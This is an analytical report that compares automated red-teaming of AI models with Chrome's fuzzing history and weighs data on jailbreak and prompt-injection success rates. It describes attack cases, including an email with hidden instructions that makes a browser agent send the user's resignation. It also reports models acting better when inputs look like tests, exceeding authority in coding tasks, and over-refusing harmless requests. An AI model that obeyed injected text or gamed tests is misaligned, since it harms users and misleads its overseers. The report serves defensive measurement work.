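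Release stages are also less distinct for AI models than for Chrome. A browser version gets only small updates after it reaches Stable, but a developer can introduce new weaknesses by connecting a model to email or giving it a new tool. The resulting system may be untested even though the model itself was tested and has not changed.

### Is software security a good guide?

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming, in which security experts attack an organisation's systems. It also argues that AI red teams lack mature tools and agreed rules for disclosing what they find, and that cyber red teams have already solved many of these problems.

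OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that found a new class of attacks on the company's browser agent. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all users. It called testing real systems continuously, reacting to failures and shipping fixes "a familiar lesson from security". The process resembles ClusterFuzz's, but OpenAI did not report how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, so it is unclear how much of the weakness the fix removed.

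Sam Pearcy disagrees with this view of AI security. In *Why Traditional Cybersecurity Won't Fix AI* (2025), he argues that a software vulnerability is a separate flaw that developers can identify, patch and check, whereas an AI system "doesn't contain bugs, it develops behaviors". He wrote this for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products and so benefits if customers think their existing tools are inadequate. But Google's results support his point about patches.

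Defenders of the comparison can reply that security teams already deal with weaknesses they can't remove. No company can ensure that its employees never fall for a scam, and OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams for this reason. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends assuming that the model is insecure and designing systems with several layers of protection around it.

This is a good defense of the comparison with cybersecurity in general, but a weaker one of the comparison with fuzzing. Fuzzing's record consists mainly of separate bugs that developers found and removed. If prompt injection is more like a scam than a memory error, the history of anti-fraud work may be a better guide to how quickly the problem will shrink.

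Another objection is that testers can't find a fault without knowing what the system is supposed to do. According to a report from the hacker conference DEF CON, summarised in Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, public red-teaming of AI models is impossible because documentation of their intended behaviour is too fragmented.

A tester doesn't need a full description of Gemini to know that it shouldn't send a passport number to a stranger, so the objection goes too far. But the objection is strong for harmful text, where reasonable people disagree about what a model should refuse. Software testers face the same difficulty with bugs outside memory safety, such as Chrome's 13-year-old sandbox bug.

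### Where the fuzzing record misleads

The fuzzing record is too optimistic a guide to red-teaming, mainly because retraining a model on a thousand attacks may leave many variants that still work. When developers fix old bugs in an open-source project, fewer remain, and Zhu and Böhme's figures suggest that OSS-Fuzz cleared much of the backlog it could reach. Attackers can also search for working variants cheaply. Shi and colleagues needed less than $10 to develop a highly successful attack on a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences.

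New models can also undo earlier progress. A bug fixed in one version of Chrome normally stays fixed because most of the code carries over to the next, but a newly trained model may differ from its predecessor in every response. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini's general abilities improved greatly from early 2024 but its resistance to injections did not improve to a similar degree, and that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

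A parser can't recognise that someone is fuzzing it, but *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Automated red-teaming follows regular patterns that a model could recognise, so the model might behave better during its developer's tests than in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

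In other ways, the fuzzing record understates what automated red-teaming can find. A fuzzer that flips bits would almost never write a persuasive email, but a language model can do so on its first attempt and change its approach after reading the reply. Red-teaming with a language model is therefore less like fuzzing than like the language-model searches of Chrome's source code in 2026, which found many bugs that fuzzers had missed.

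Developers also have information that outside attackers lack. OpenAI's attacker can read the browser agent's private reasoning after each attempt, which shows why an attack failed. Anyone can read Chromium's source code, so Google has no comparable advantage. This extra information, and the period before release when outsiders have no access, could let an AI developer find a larger share of weaknesses before outsiders do than Google did with Chrome.

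Finally, one round of training can weaken many attacks at once. The drop from 92% to 18% in Google's replay involved five tools that were not in the training data, and attacks made of random fragments stopped working in the calendar scenario. A typical patch for a fuzzing bug repairs only one mistake, so Chrome's engineers had to design separate safeguards, such as MiraclePtr, to protect against a whole class of bugs.

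## Have outsiders found less in AI models as developers automated their testing?

Public data isn't enough to tell whether outsiders have found less, because no AI developer seems to publish anything like the yearly counts from Chromium's issue tracker. Figures that developers and outside testers released in 2025 and 2026 do indicate that bypasses that unlock a whole class of forbidden requests have become much harder to find in the best-defended models. But outsiders still find lesser bypasses in these models within days of a release.

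### Reports, success rates and effort

Some published figures count reports, some give the success rate per attempt, and others give the effort needed for a first success. Suppose outsiders send a model 10,000 attacks in a year, 1% work, and every success is reported. The developer receives 100 reports, and an attacker needs 100 attempts on average for a first success. By the next year, automated testing has helped the developer cut the success rate to 0.2%, but outsiders now send 100,000 attacks. Reports double to 200, even though an attacker now needs 500 attempts on average for a first success.

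In this example, the effort is one divided by the success rate because every attempt has the same chance of working. But real attackers learn from their failures. An expert may work for seven hours before anything succeeds and then repeat the attack in seconds, so a model that was hard to break the first time can be easy to break again.

The number of reports is the measure closest to Chromium's data, but developers publish it least. In one of the few published examples, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports by September 2025, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety and security* (2025). Some of them led to fixes. Without an earlier or later total, this number can't show a trend. AISI also had access to tools and design details that OpenAI keeps private,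 so it was not a typical outsider.

### Success rates for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on 3 September 2026, gives the most detailed recent success rates. OpenAI used attacking models, including GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks against its earlier models, then tested Astra on a fixed set of these prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that each model refused, without the extra filters in OpenAI's products.

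| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The enormous apparent improvement may be exaggerated, because the attackers had written these prompts to defeat earlier models and one would expect Sol to do badly on them. High refusal rates against old attacks also don't show how Astra would handle new ones, as Google found when it tested Gemini 2.5. To guard against training to the test, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose output it had not used to train Astra.

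OpenAI also ran attackers that read each answer and change their approach over several turns. The model passes this test only if it resists all of a set number of attempts, which is much stricter than an average. A model that resists 99.9% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of resisting 1,000 in a row. Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers quite unlike those in its training.

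Letting an attacker persist can greatly change the success rate. VentureBeat cites a test of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. Developers also allow different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat's comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods notes that Anthropic reported success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 from campaigns of 200 attempts. Readers therefore can't compare percentages between companies, or even within one company, without checking how many tries the attacker had.

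Both OpenAI and an outside company, Gray Swan, have measured how often prompt injection succeeds. In OpenAI's test, which uses GPT-Red, the success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of 18. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attacks, ran 1,810 attacks from its own red-teaming arena. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, or by a factor of about three.

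The 15 attempts don't explain the difference. If all of Gray Swan's scenarios were equally hard, its figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a 3.5-fold fall. A more likely reason is that OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra as well as to test it. Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to how Astra handles other people's attacks, but it may also be too favourable, because the attacks date from April 2026 or earlier and their creators probably had no chance to adapt them to Astra.

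A model can also lower its attackers' success rate by refusing more requests of every kind. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI acknowledges that a general tendency to refuse may explain some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family. A patch for a memory bug rarely has this side effect, since a parser that rejects over-long notes can still open every valid one.

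These success rates don't form a long series either. OpenAI retires a test once its models pass it nearly every time, and it has dropped two prompt-injection tests that appeared in earlier system cards. It also changes its policies and graders, and warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with those from new ones.

### How long an expert needs

The best evidence on effort comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. They count a jailbreak as successful only if the model answers nearly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

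In one test, an expert needed ten minutes to get a leading AI system to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. In another test, on a system released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method. The time needed rose about fortyfold, but the finished attacks worked about equally well, so their success rate alone would have shown almost no progress.

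Two systems are too few to show a trend, though, and AISI doesn't name them. If different companies made them, some of the increase may reflect differences between the companies rather than change over time. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, said in a talk that his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about five hours for others. The time needed can therefore differ tenfold between companies, even for models from the same period.

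The subject of the request matters even more. According to the summary of the same talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, breaking a model took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The first system in AISI's comparison also took ten minutes to break for biology, so developers seem to have made great progress on the requests that worried them most and much less on others. Davies found that models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break than models that companies keep on their own servers.

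It is unclear how much of the added effort is due to automated testing. AISI credits safety training, monitoring software that checks conversations as they happen, and greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Automated red-teaming can help with all of these, but a company could add a monitor without automating any of its testing. AISI found that general improvements in the models explain little. In data from its public contest for attacking AI agents, a model's score on a standard test of ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

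By the time of that report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It found another in OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5, and this jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### Searches that found nothing serious

Two campaigns in 2026 had different results. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, mainly to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. The table compares the searches of Fable 5 with those of Astra.

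| Who searched | Model | Known effort | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers, private firms and Anthropic's staff | Fable 5, before release | Thousands of hours in total | A universal jailbreak | None found |
| Amazon researchers | Fable 5 | Unknown, but they had a result within three days of release | Getting the model to find software vulnerabilities | Found |
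| OpenAI's automated attackers | Astra | About 200,000 GPU-hours for the part OpenAI measured | Help with developing software exploits | Found, but OpenAI gives no number |
| Four private firms | Astra | Not stated | Forbidden help that is still of useful quality | None found that met the criteria |

Anthropic says that none of Fable 5's testers, who included AISI, had found a universal jailbreak. A failed search gives only a lower limit on the effort needed to succeed. That limit seems far above the seven hours of AISI's earlier test, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Several teams shared the thousands of hours spent on Fable 5, they were testing cyber safeguards instead of biological ones, and they may have spent much of the time on narrower attacks.

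Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had no quick way to verify its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic calls this bypass minor in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's report could check it. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks ordinary programming work more often.

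The timing of the Amazon bypass resembles that of a bug that an outsider found in its first week in Chrome's Stable channel. But Amazon is one of Anthropic's partners in a programme for defensive security work, so its researchers may have known the system better than most outsiders and may have started before the release.

OpenAI's software and four outside firms searched for jailbreaks in Astra under different standards, so the results don't show that the software found jailbreaks the firms had missed. OpenAI reports that its own attackers obtained some help with exploits. A jailbreak from an outside firm had to make the model do things that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI then checked how much the jailbreak had reduced the model's abilities, since an attack can degrade a model's answers until they are useless. Some of OpenAI's own finds might have failed this test.

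OpenAI's attackers could also read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, while the outside firms learned only which safeguard had blocked them. Ordinary users see even less than the firms did, so it is somewhat reassuring that the firms found nothing that qualified. It would be more reassuring if OpenAI had stated how long they searched.

The 200,000 GPU-hours equal 1,000 chips running for a little over eight days, and they count only the computing done by the model under attack. Google published both the effort and the number of bugs for Chrome's fuzzers in 2016. OpenAI published the effort for Astra but not the number of jailbreaks, so outsiders can't calculate the yield or compare it with an earlier model's.

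### Who found the attacks on ChatGPT Atlas?

OpenAI began working on defences against prompt injection long before it released ChatGPT Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. But Fortune (2025) reported on 23 October that several people had already posted successful attacks on social media. In one of them, a web page made the agent copy a malicious link without detecting it, and the user might later paste that link.

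Two months later, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker had found strategies that did not appear in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. In OpenAI's example, an attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI's automated attacker found some strategies that people had missed, but OpenAI did not report how many of the outsiders' attacks the software had missed, or how many attacks both had found. With those numbers, one could estimate how many attacks remained undiscovered, just as one could estimate the number of undiscovered Chrome bugs by comparing ClusterFuzz's list with outsiders'.

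The new strategies also don't count as caught before release, because the released agent was already vulnerable to them. In Chrome's terms, they were latent bugs, and as far as OpenAI knows, it found them before attackers did.

### What counts as a bypass?

The Amazon case led Anthropic to propose a severity scale, since AI companies and governments had no agreed way to judge such a report. In the draft from Anthropic, a jailbreak for cyberattacks gets points for four things:

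- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

The total places each jailbreak in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each band is several times more serious than the one below, so a simple count of jailbreaks would hide large differences in severity.

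The first criterion makes the numbers hard to compare over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover this flaw before anyone knew of it would rank as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond. But the number of severe jailbreaks could fall from year to year because freely available tools had improved, even if the safeguards were as weak as before. A memory error in Chrome doesn't become less severe when other browsers get worse. To be useful for comparing years, the data would have to keep each jailbreak's original rating and also record how well the safeguards held, regardless of what other tools could do.

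Developers and outsiders can also disagree about whether a bypass happened. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that a researcher claimed to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. To check this, an outsider would need the full conversation, access to the same version of the model and its safeguards, and a view on what counts as dangerous.

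A shared scale would at least make such disputes easier to settle. Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common rating system, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The number of submissions will depend on the programme's rules and how many people take part, as it does for Chrome.

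### What a table like Chromium's would require

OpenAI's account of the search for jailbreaks in Astra doesn't break down the results by finder, date or stage of release, and neither do Anthropic's posts on Fable 5. Those three details made it possible to compare internal and outside reports on Chrome. The table lists what a developer would have to record for each failure.

| Information | In Chromium's tracker | For an AI model |
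|---|---|---|
| Finder | ClusterFuzz, Google's staff or an outsider | Automated attacker, staff, invited tester or uninvited outsider |
| Date | Date of the report | Date of the first successful attack and date of the report |
| Stage of release | Head, Beta or Stable | In training, in limited testing or public, with the versions of the model and its safeguards |
| Severity | The security team's rating | A rating on a shared scale, fixed at the time of discovery |
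| Duplicates | A link to the original report | A rule for when two attacks use the same weakness |
| Fix | Date of the fix | Date of the fix, and the success rate of new attacks afterwards |
| Effort | Not recorded | Attempts, computing time and working hours |

Invited testers need their own category. The firms that tested Astra and the government experts who tested Fable 5 don't work for the developers, but they search before release and with special access. Counting them as outsiders would make a larger testing programme look like a rise in outside finds, while counting them as internal would credit the developer's automated tools with work done by people.

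OpenAI already publishes one count of failures found before release, although it covers ordinary work with no attacker. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, would handle 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff. OpenAI flagged 42 serious cases of misbehaviour, such as exceeding the agent's authority, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. GPT-6 Sol showed signs of recognising a test in 4.76% of the tasks, against 0.75% in the original traffic, so it might have behaved better than it would in real use. But the improvement was about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks in which any of the compared models had shown such signs.

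A company that runs a model on its own servers could collect better data on outsiders' attempts than Google has for Chrome, because every attack on the model has to pass through those servers. When outsiders fuzz Chrome on their own computers, Google never learns about the runs that find nothing. The developer of a hosted model could estimate how many attacks outsiders made each month and how many worked, so it could tell a change in the model from a change in the number of attackers. It would first have to distinguish attacks from ordinary use, and it would miss attacks by customers whose data it has promised not to keep.

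Developers have a reason to keep the attacks secret, because variants of a published jailbreak may still work after retraining. But they could publish monthly totals by finder, severity and stage of release, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from them.

A cheaper alternative would be to repeat the same search on every new model. An outside team could spend up to 100 hours on each, with the same list of forbidden requests and the same definition of success, and publish how long it took to find the first universal jailbreak. AISI's comparison of two systems is already close to this. The team would get better with practice and stronger AI tools, so even a constant time would suggest that the safeguards had improved.
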